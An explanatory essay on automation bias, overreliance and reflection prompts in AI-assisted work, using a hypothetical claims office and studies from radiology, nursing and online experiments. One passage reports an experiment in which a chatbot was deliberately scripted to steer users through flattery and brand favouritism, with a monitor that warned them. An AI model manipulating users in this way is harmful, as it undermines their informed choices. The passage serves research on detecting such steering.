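# Reflection Steps in AI-Assisted Work and the Freedom to Challenge Automated Recommendations

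## Why people accept wrong recommendations and stay silent

Computer systems now make recommendations in much office and clinical work, such as which invoice looks fraudulent, which patient may have an infection, or which applicant to interview. Many organisations have a person accept, change or reject these recommendations, and rely on that person to catch the system's mistakes. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cautions that it assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, and that they don't always do so.

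At a hypothetical insurer, software sends claims officers 1,000 recommendations a day, each to pay a claim in full, pay it in part or refuse it. Of these, 950 are right and 50 are wrong, and nobody knows in advance which are wrong.

Each of the 1,000 is an *automated recommendation*, an output of an AI or rule-based system that a person has to accept, change or reject. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, as when an officer refuses a valid claim because the software proposed refusal. *Underreliance* is rejecting a right one, as when an officer turns down a valid claim for a stolen bicycle, against the software's advice, because the software got a bicycle claim wrong last week. An *override* is any decision that departs from the recommendation, wise or not, such as paying €900 where the software proposed €400. *Challenge* is broader and covers every act by which an employee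 contests a recommendation, including sending the file to a supervisor or stopping a batch of payments because the amounts look odd.

*Psychological safety* is the belief, shared by the members of a team, that nobody will punish or humiliate them for asking a question, disagreeing or admitting an error. A claims team has it if an officer can say at the Monday meeting that two of her overrides last week were mistakes, and her colleagues then discuss what misled her.

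### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Psychologists first identified it in aircraft cockpits.

An error of commission is doing the wrong thing on the system's advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an aircraft on autopilot drifts off its altitude, no alert sounds, and the pilot doesn't act on the altimeter in front of him. Similarly,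 when no fraud flag comes up, a claims officer might pay for damage that happened two days before the policy began.

In both cases, the contrary evidence must have been available to the person; otherwise they were just unlucky. Jovchevski and colleagues add that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload arguably fall outside the concept too. That seems right, and it affects who gets the blame, because if an officer has twenty seconds per file, the problem is the staffing.

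One explanation for why people accept wrong recommendations is that checking takes effort, and accepting lets them skip it. Another is that they credit the machine with more competence than it has. The two are hard to separate in practice because a good system encourages both. Drawing on earlier reviews, Romeo and Conti (2025) argue in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that people are more likely to trust a recommendation unduly when it is harder to verify. They also argue that more accurate systems earn more trust, so users look less closely at the errors that remain. A claims officer whose software is right 19 times in 20 is rewarded nearly every time she accepts its recommendation, so she will probably make a habit of accepting.

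Automation bias may largely be the ordinary way people take advice when they are unsure, rather than a response to machines in particular. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

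### Noticing, judging, acting

A wrong recommendation leads to a right decision only if someone notices a problem, judges that the recommendation is wrong, and acts on that judgement. Each step can fail on its own.

People make omission errors when they fail to notice a problem that the automation did not flag. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they read the same images with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with the product's mistakes, including 14 cancers that it failed to mark. On those 14, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

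Eye-tracking data hint at the reason. Readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who interpreted this as "reduced search effort". But a 6% drop in fixations is small compared with the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may well have looked straight at the tumour and taken the missing AI mark to mean there was none, which would be an error of judgement rather than attention. The study was also small, every reader did the unaided round first, and the readers had little experience of working with AI.

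In this experiment, the harm came from cancers the product failed to mark. Surprisingly, its false alarms did no such harm. On 14 cancer-free cases that it wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and only 21% without.

Judging evidence is separate from seeing it, because people can see evidence against a recommendation and still accept it. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, where the user never consults the contradicting evidence, from "strong" automation bias, where the user is aware of it and follows the system anyway. An interruption that makes people look again might help with weak bias, but people with strong bias have already seen the evidence.

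Sánchez regards a 2023 experiment on mammograms as the clearest estimate of what wrong advice does to trained people. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard classification that helps determine what happens to the patient next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category each time. For the first 10 images the suggestion was always right, which gave the readers grounds to trust it. For 12 of the following 40 it was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* supplies the make-up of the three groups:

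| Readers | Number | Mean experience with mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were indistinguishable when the advice was good, but even the veterans got more than half the cases wrong when it was bad. The novices gave the supposed AI a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own skill two out of ten. Someone who believes both will defer whenever she and the machine disagree, and it's hard to call that irrational given her beliefs.

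The experiment has serious limits, though. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so the fall from 80% to 20% compares one set of cases with another, and some of the 12 may have been hard for anyone. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. The error rate, 30%, was also far above that of systems in clinical use. It isn't clear how this affected the results, since people who meet an error in every third case have more chance to grow wary than a claims officer who meets one in twenty. The experiment establishes that radiologists at all levels are susceptible, but a hospital can't use it to predict how many errors to expect.

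Later studies correct some of these problems and find smaller effects. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes an unaided comparison. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable dropped from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63% with or without it. Each percentage is based on 30 readings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, who shifted 30% of genuine AI recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. Six breast radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before forming their own view. This study, too, used an error rate well above normal and very few readers. A trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI-literacy training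 suggests that being forewarned about AI does not reliably protect against following wrong advice.

Some people correctly judge that a recommendation is wrong and comply anyway. *Nurses vs. AI*, from Becker's Hospital Review, relays what a nurse, Ms. Beebe, told the Wall Street Journal. An alert had flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after a sepsis flag. She needed a physician's approval to override it, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. UC Davis told the newspaper that algorithms are meant as a starting point for clinical assessment.

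Objecting to a wrong recommendation doesn't always stop it. Adam Hart, an experienced nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis flag came up for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American, the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as protocol required. Hart examined the patient and found a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys had failed, and Euronews (2025) explains that staff must manage such patients carefully to avoid overloading them. He objected but was told to proceed. He had done everything an organisation could ask of a reviewer, and the outcome now depended on whether anyone with authority would listen.

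These two nurses' accounts in the press can't show how common the problem is, but they do show what kind of problem it is. A pop-up asking Beebe whether she was sure about the alert would have changed nothing, since she was already sure it was wrong. A rule and a possible penalty stopped her from acting on that judgement, and in some workplaces managers penalise staff simply for departing from the system. A speak-up policy would not have helped the mammography readers who missed the unmarked cancers, because they didn't know there was anything to report. Fear and inattention need different remedies, and an organisation that sees only the final "accept" click can't tell which of them it has.

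The claims office makes the arithmetic plain. The number of errors corrected is the number of wrong recommendations multiplied by three proportions:

corrected = wrong × share noticed × share of those judged wrong × share of those acted on

Suppose officers notice something odd in 40 of the 50 bad recommendations each day, conclude that the software is wrong in 30 of those, and act on 15. The other 35 bad decisions go out. If a better prompt made officers notice all 50, they would correct only about 19, assuming the later proportions stay the same, because they would still doubt themselves in a quarter of the cases and be too afraid to act in half of the rest. Removing the fear instead would raise the number corrected to 30. But in an office where officers notice only 10 of the 50, removing the fear could not raise it above 10. These numbers are made up, and in real offices the steps surely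 affect one another (people who expect a rebuff may stop looking). Still, an office that spends money on the wrong step will correct few additional decisions.

### How much doubt is the right amount

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in 2026 that staff should decide how closely to scrutinise a recommendation based on the relative accuracy of human and machine, because blanket scepticism causes errors of its own.

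There is evidence that people also reject correct recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake discount its advice even when it outperforms them. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, now an old model. Physicians with access scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. One possible explanation is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions, though the trial didn't test this. According to Medical Economics, a JAMA essay from August 2026 argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a physician's oversight may make care worse. The essay is a perspective piece and relies partly on simulated exams, but anyone who assumes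 human review has no downside needs to address its argument.

Suppose that 30 of the software's 50 daily errors in the claims office fall among 100 flood claims, and the other 20 among the remaining 900 claims. Suppose too that officers get one in ten claims of any type wrong when they work without the software. The office would make 100 errors a day if officers decided every claim themselves, twice as many as if they accepted every recommendation unread. It would make 30 if they decided the flood claims themselves and accepted the recommendations on the rest.

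People can't challenge errors they don't know about, and the person using a system usually can't tell where its errors are. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did, across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't discover error rates like these from their own work.

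The person at the desk has information about the individual case. The software's average accuracy is a guide to how closely to check when nothing about the case stands out. Once Hart had seen the catheter, he had a specific reason against giving that patient the standard dose of fluids, and higher average accuracy would not have made the fluids any safer for her.

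## Making people judge before they accept

One way to get a reviewer to form her own view is to hide all or part of the recommendation until she has done some work. Researchers call this design a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes people reason for themselves before they can proceed. Doctors have used the idea for longer, in checklists and short pauses to interrupt their first impressions before a diagnosis.

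The case for making people judge a recommendation before they accept it starts from a guess about how people use advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each recommendation, and instead decide whether to follow the system based on a general impression of how good it is. If so, adding information to the screen won't help much, because people already skip the information they have.

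Forcing can only help with noticing and judging, not with the kind of rule that made Ms. Beebe comply with the sepsis alert.

### Four designs and the ways round them

In the design that Buçinca and colleagues call "update", the person first decides without help, then sees the recommendation and its explanation and can keep or change her answer. At the claims office, an officer would read the file on a burst pipe, enter €900, and only then learn that the software proposes €400. The system can store both figures, so a manager could tell the claims on which the officer already agreed with the software from those on which she changed her answer to match it.

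An officer in a hurry can easily get around the requirement to judge first by typing €500 on every file, waiting for the software's figure and copying it. Her first answers will bear no relation to the claims, so someone checking the records may notice. That check won't catch a colleague who has learned what the software usually proposes and enters that. The design can also fail with honest users, because someone who has committed to €900 may keep defending it when €400 is right.

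A delay only requires the user to wait. In the "wait" version, participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the recommendation appeared. The researchers hoped that people would use the time to work out their own answer, then test the recommendation against it. But an officer can spend the 30 seconds on her email, and a system can record only how long a file stayed open, not whether anyone was thinking about it. The message was also untrue, because the AI was simulated and had nothing to process. Participants were unlikely to discover this in a fifteen-minute experiment, but staff who see the message every day probably would, and they would resent it (on 1,000 claims a day, it adds more than eight hours of waiting).

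The system can also show its recommendation only on request. Participants in the "on demand" version could press a button labelled "See AI's suggestion". The reasoning is that people sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea, but may pay attention to advice they ask for. An officer can get around this by pressing the button at once, which turns the design back into the ordinary one with an extra click. The system can record whether and when she pressed it, and a press two seconds after opening a ten-page file shows that she hadn't read the file first. An officer who distrusts the software may never press the button, and so miss its correct recommendations as well.

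A partial explanation shows some of the system's reasoning and leaves the user to complete it. For example, the claims software might show the repair cost it read from the invoice and the policy clause it applied, but leave the officer to calculate the payment. The software can record her calculation and compare it with its own. She can get round this by guessing the missing step. If the final recommendation is also on the screen, she can accept it and ignore the explanation.

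### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three of these designs on 199 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

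Everyone worked through two blocks of questions, each with a different design. The simulated AI was right three times in four. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate on the plate, so it proposed replacing something already low in carbohydrate. Some participants had no AI. Others had one of two ordinary designs that showed the recommendation and an explanation immediately, one of which also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The rest had a forcing design.

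| Finding the main source of carbohydrate | No AI | Recommendation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct answers on the questions that the AI got wrong. But people who never saw the AI got 49% of those questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. On the stricter test, which also required the best replacement, correct answers rose from 3% to 9%, and the drop in overreliance was small enough to be due to chance.

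Overall, forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy. The gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions would by itself have raised total accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. The averages imply that people in the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, finding the carbohydrate about 67% of the time instead of 72%. A gap that small may well be noise, but you would also expect it if people who think harder about recommendations reject more of the good ones.

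If the gap is real, then at the rates from the meal experiment, forcing would correct nine or ten more of the claims office's 50 wrong recommendations a day but spoil nearly 50 of the 950 right ones. These numbers are not reliable enough to plan on, because claims officers presumably know more about claims than online workers know about carbohydrates. Still, when a system is accurate, a little underreliance is enough to cancel the gains from forcing. Forcing would do better on the 100 flood claims, where the software is wrong 30 times. At the same rates, it would correct about six decisions and spoil three or four. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

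The experiment may also overstate how well forcing would work in an office. The researchers recruited 260 people and dropped 49 who, on more than 55% of the questions, chose an ingredient that was not on the plate. Dropping them is reasonable in a study of how people think, but they were probably clicking through without looking, and an office can't remove such people from its results.

### Who benefits, and who minds

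The forcing designs helped people, but participants rated them as more complex than the ordinary ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted and preferred them slightly less, although those differences could be chance. Stronger evidence of a trade-off comes from a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least and found hardest. Some of this correlation may have little to do with design, since anyone who trusts a system more will follow it more and so score worse when it is wrong. Employers also can't use the experiment to choose among the three forcing designs, because accuracy and ratings did not differ significantly between them.

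*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Riva, who expects professionals in medicine and law to be more willing to tolerate such friction. For routine decisions, Riva expects users to abandon any system that demands effort. Most employees can't abandon the software their employer has chosen, but they can avoid the effort by typing €500 into every file.

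The effect of forcing may also depend on personality. Buçinca and colleagues used four questions to measure participants' *need for cognition*, the psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. Forcing raised the share of fully correct answers on the AI's mistakes from 2% to 11% among high scorers. The rise among low scorers was from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers worry that forcing widens the gap between people who were already doing well and everyone else.

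The evidence for that worry is weaker than it sounds. On the simpler question of where the carbohydrate was, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. An effect that is significant in one half of a sample but not the other isn't good evidence that the halves differ. Surprisingly, with the ordinary designs, the people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's mistakes more often on that question (77% against 50%). One reason is that the other group made more mistakes of their own, so they disagreed with the AI without being right.

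People with a high need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while people with a low need for cognition rated the two about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might suit people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, since they seem not to mind it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* starts from a similar idea, that support should vary with the person. It cites earlier findings that people with a high need for cognition also gain more from explanations given without a recommendation.

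### When forcing fails

A later experiment makes stricter forcing look less promising. Vejandla and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), tested three forcing designs on 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. The AI's recommendations were biased, and none of the designs reduced the effect of that bias. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

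A likely reason that forcing helped with meals and not with psychiatric patients is that the mistakes in the meal task were visible. If the AI overlooked the rice, for example, people could see the rice in the photograph. Nobody can check in the same way whether a patient will become violent, because it has not happened yet. Bias is also hard to see in a single case. If software slightly overstates the risk for one ethnic group, each recommendation may look reasonable by itself, so thinking longer about one patient does not reveal the bias. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations.

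The form of the advice may matter more than any pause before it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the system instead flagged something about the case without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased.

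A flag of this kind adds no delay or extra click, but the person still has to make the decision. At the claims office, the software could report that a repair bill is unusually high for that model of car without recommending refusal. The office would give up plain recommendations, which are right and quick to use on most claims, but this could be worthwhile for decisions where the software may be biased. However, the experiment did not compare flags with forcing, and a descriptive flag can also be wrong.

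Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a different kind of forcing on 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation. In one version it displayed a warning when it detected steering, and in another it also required the user to write a response.

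Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings alone reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write something, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. With about 30 people in each group, the study can't show that the writing did harm, but there was no sign that it helped. *Who Does What?*, which describes the roles people assign to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

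In the chatbot study, the warnings changed what people did without making them better at pointing out manipulation. Four fifths of the participants never flagged a manipulative message. So a forcing step, or any other interruption, may work in part by making people less inclined to follow advice in general. That is useful when the advice is bad, but in an office where 19 recommendations in 20 are good, it would look a lot like underreliance.

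### Why an explanation doesn't do the same job

A system's explanation can help people spot faulty reasoning only if they examine it, and often they don't. Many designers have hoped that explanations would let them avoid this friction, but Buçinca and colleagues point to studies in which the mere presence of an explanation made a system seem more competent and increased overreliance.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this on a large scale. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw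 a heat map of the regions that influenced it, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model.

People who read a written explanation followed the AI more than people who saw only its prediction, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right, the explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. Among the correct predictions, the advantage of written explanations was most noticeable where dermatologists had rated them as poor.

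The explanations misled people without inventing much. In one case, the AI had mistaken a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation described how one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is one of the signs doctors look for, so someone who knows only that will find the explanation convincing. They would need a dermatologist's expertise to see that it proves little about this mole.

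Across all 12 images, however, people with written explanations gained 7.7 points and people with bare predictions gained 4.8, although the overall differences between formats could be chance. Following an AI more closely improves overall results when it is right ten times in twelve. On these figures, the written explanation would do more harm than good, compared with the bare prediction, only if the AI were wrong in more than about two cases in five. But an organisation that employs a reviewer to catch mistakes needs her for the two wrong cases, and people did worse on those with the explanation. Most of the overall improvement also came from recognising harmless moles rather than from finding cancers.

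In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the condition in each photograph. Their accuracy did not fall significantly when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they were given, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author as saying this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas other people use the explanation to form an opinion.

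That account is plausible, but the physicians' resilience may partly reflect their low accuracy without AI. They put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so a wrong suggestion could not lower their accuracy much. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and outperformed the physicians only when the AI was right. The claim that physicians do best with a prediction alone rests on a difference that was not statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) correctly notes. The written explanations did help physicians match their confidence more closely to whether they were right.

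Xu and colleagues found that final accuracy was practically the same whether people answered before seeing the AI's output or saw it first, among both the public and the physicians. Half the designs in both experiments had people answer first, as in Buçinca's "update" design. In the other half, people saw the AI's output first and then reconsidered with it hidden. If experts are safer because they arrive with a hypothesis, asking everyone for one first should have improved accuracy.

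Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians answer first. They rely on the share of participants who were "deferential", meaning never right when the AI was wrong. Among the public, that share was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. The measure is also crude, because each member of the public saw only two wrong predictions. Someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 70% of the time would still get both wrong about one time in eleven and be counted as deferential. Answering first is probably a good idea for other reasons, including the record it leaves, but this study doesn't show that it leads to better decisions.

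Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem without it. This fits the other results fairly well. Checking the AI's advice about a meal meant looking for the starchiest food on the plate, which was the task itself, and a member of the public could not have checked a written explanation about a mole without the skill she was using the AI to replace.

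It may also explain the mixed result for partial explanations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that, in de Jong and colleagues (2025), showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with showing no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. Perhaps people could follow a complete solution until they reached the mistake, but had to work out the rest of a partial one before they had anything to check. If so, designers who withhold part of the reasoning to make people think may be hiding the step that would have shown them the error.

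Suppose the claims software refuses a claim "because the policy lapsed on 3 March and the damage occurred on 5 March". An officer can check both dates in seconds, and she will find out if the policyholder renewed on 1 March. If the software instead refuses it "because the claim resembles earlier cases of fraud", she can't check that reason without investigating the claim herself. The experiment with the moles suggests that she may find it persuasive anyway.

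## What a reflection prompt should ask

Hiding or delaying a recommendation gives an officer a chance to think, but no guidance on what to think about. A *reflection prompt* is a question or task in the workflow that asks a person to reason about a recommendation before acting on it. A crude example is a box that reads "Have you checked this?" above a button marked "Yes". An officer can press that button on every file without opening any of them, and an officer who does open a file gets no hint about what might be wrong with it.

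### Ten subjects for a question

*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten types of question that someone could usefully consider before following a recommendation. The taxonomy builds on Socratic questioning, a teaching method that uses systematic questions to draw out people's assumptions and reasons. It combines an existing list for teachers with a bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly have about AI systems. The teachers' list sorts Socratic questions by the part of thinking they address, such as purpose, information or implications, but doesn't cover software. The question bank is mostly about data and models, with little about the person deciding or the person affected.

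Their own sample questions are for doctors and teachers. For the claims office, the ten types might look like this:

| Subject | What the question should bring out | Example for a claims officer |
|---|---|---|
| Case information | Whether the data are complete and reliable | The file lists one earlier water claim. When was it, and was it in the same room? |
| Relevance of data | Whether the data behind the recommendation matter in this case | The software gave most weight to the claim arriving 11 days after the policy began. Does that matter for a hailstorm? |
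| Dataset | Whether the system learned from cases like this one | The software learned mainly from claims on houses. What is different about this houseboat? |
| Causal structure | Whether the recommendation follows from the data | The policyholder has claimed three times in two years. Does it follow that this claim is false? |
| Alternatives | Other possible decisions | Could you pay for the broken window now and ask for a receipt for the camera? |
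| The decision-maker's assumptions | What she takes for granted | What did you expect to find before you looked at the photographs? |
| Stakeholder preferences | What the people affected want | Would the policyholder prefer a repair to a cash payment? |
| Consequences | What the decision could lead to | If this refusal is wrong, how long will the family be without heating? |
| Change | A small step that would make a better outcome possible | Which missing document would allow you to pay, and has anyone asked for it? |
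| Model behaviour | Rules and thresholds in the system | The software refuses claims that arrive after 30 days. This one came on day 31. Why was it late? |

Only some of these questions are likely to expose a wrong recommendation. Questions about case information, relevance and causal structure direct the officer to the evidence. A question about consequences may lead her to spend longer on the file, but a family's cold house is not evidence that the refusal is wrong.

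An officer can answer the questions about the houseboat and the 30-day limit only because each includes a fact about the software. Fischer and colleagues pair every type of question with the information a designer would need to write it, such as a description of the training data or a list of the factors that most influenced the output. Without that information, a question about the dataset becomes "Is the training data representative?", which no claims officer can answer. Fischer and colleagues warn against asking users to assess how well a system performs, because this would unfairly shift responsibility from developers and regulators to users.

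Turning an explanation into a question may be enough to make people examine it. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues that rephrased explanations such as "the patient has the flu because of a headache" as questions such as "if the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" People were better at judging the logic when they read the question. The causal-structure question in the table rephrases "refuse, because of three earlier claims" in the same way.

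Fischer and colleagues have not tested whether questions from their taxonomy improve decisions. They discussed the taxonomy with an orthopaedic surgeon, an orthopaedic researcher and three education researchers, who all thought it relevant. One of the education researchers said that teachers "feel the need to be more critical, but do not know how". The surgeon and the orthopaedic researcher thought questions might interrupt the habits that form over a day of similar patients, but said that questions should help rather than irritate, and that their usefulness depends on the specific application. The surgeon also suggested giving a brief reason to consider the question.

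Fischer and colleagues cite some indirect support from reviews of diagnostic reasoning, in which encouraging reflection worked better than checklists or feedback, and from studies in which Socratic questioning improved students' critical thinking. But a student working through a problem is in a different position from an officer who already has an answer on her screen and 60 more files to read.

### Supplying the objection

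A prompt can also give the officer a criticism instead of asking her to find one. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) calls such criticisms *provocations*, short texts that name the risks, biases or limits of an AI suggestion and point to alternatives.

The researchers built provocations into a tool for shortlisting, or picking a few items from a long list, such as the job applicants to interview. The user loads the list and states a goal, and the AI suggests factors for ranking the items. In one version, each factor came with its own provocation, a plain factual warning of no more than two sentences. The other version showed only the factors. Twenty-four people took part, each using only one version.

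Suppose the claims office wants to choose 50 claims for home inspection, and the software suggests ranking them by the number of earlier claims. A provocation might read: "Households in flood-prone streets claim often without being dishonest. Consider comparing each household with its neighbours."

Drosos and colleagues found that provocations can induce critical thinking, including thinking about one's own reasoning. They also identified five factors that affected how people experienced provocations: the task's urgency, its importance, the person's knowledge of it, their sense of responsibility, and whether they could act on the provocation. Being able to act is the most useful factor for anyone writing a prompt to consider. An officer can't do anything with "This factor may be biased", but she can make the comparison suggested in the text about flood-prone streets.

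It is hard to estimate from this study how many errors provocations would prevent, because its main purpose was to understand people's experience and a shortlist rarely has one right answer to score against. The design also had a drawback. Every suggestion, good or bad, came with a provocation, so the presence of one didn't help people tell which suggestions to distrust. If a criticism accompanied all 1,000 recommendations in the claims office, officers would presumably reject some of the right ones too.

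The two groups of researchers also differ about who should write prompts. Drosos and colleagues used a language model, which let them tailor each criticism to its suggestion. Fischer and colleagues advise against this because the questions could be irrelevant or unreliable, and a leading question could steer someone towards a bad decision. They would rather have designers write the questions with experts. That sounds right for quality, but no expert can write 1,000 questions a day. A workable compromise is for experienced officers to write one or two questions for each type of claim, with gaps that the software fills from the file, such as the date on an invoice. The software may fill a gap wrongly, but an officer can check a date more easily than a whole criticism.

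### Assumptions against what-ifs

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question. Their participants reviewed AI-written plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now display for carrying out a request. Each plan came with a draft based on it.

The 214 participants lived in Britain or the United States and spent about an hour online on five writing tasks, such as finding themes in product reviews, tidying council minutes and summarising a news article. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts. The researchers had planted one error in each of three of the five plans and carried it over into the draft. One plan had a step that made no sense, one left out an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

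Participants rated how ready the work was to use, then went through one of four conditions. The assumptions screen asked them to pick a step and say what the AI might have assumed, either by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. The what-if screen asked them to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group saw both screens, assumptions first, and the control group only pressed "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted error.

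Ghosh and colleagues found only one significant difference in overreliance between groups, which was between the assumptions prompt, where it was lowest, and the what-if prompt, where it was highest (p = 0.008). People who just pressed the "Proceed" button fell somewhere in between, and neither prompt differed significantly from the button. In their abstract, they write that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", which most readers will take to mean that it beat having no prompt, but the study didn't show this. The what-if prompt may have increased overreliance, rather than the assumptions prompt reducing it.

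Even the one significant result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests. The two groups had 95 people in total, but the reported effect size implies that the test treated their answers on the three faulty plans as about 285 independent observations. Someone who skims one plan will probably skim the next, so one person's answers aren't independent of each other.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a statistical model that allows for repeated answers from the same person and adjusts for differences between people, such as their trust in AI. It covers accuracy on all five plans, so it also counts people who saw an error where there was none. The results are puzzling when set beside the unadjusted ranking:

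| Prompt | People | Unadjusted rank for accuracy | Accuracy in the adjusted model, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1 (best) | 33% |
| Both | 59 | 2 | 42% |
| None | 60 | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 50 | 4 (worst) | 58% |

In the adjusted model as published, the odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). Yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the adjusted figures as consistent with the unadjusted ones and interpret them as showing fewer mistakes.

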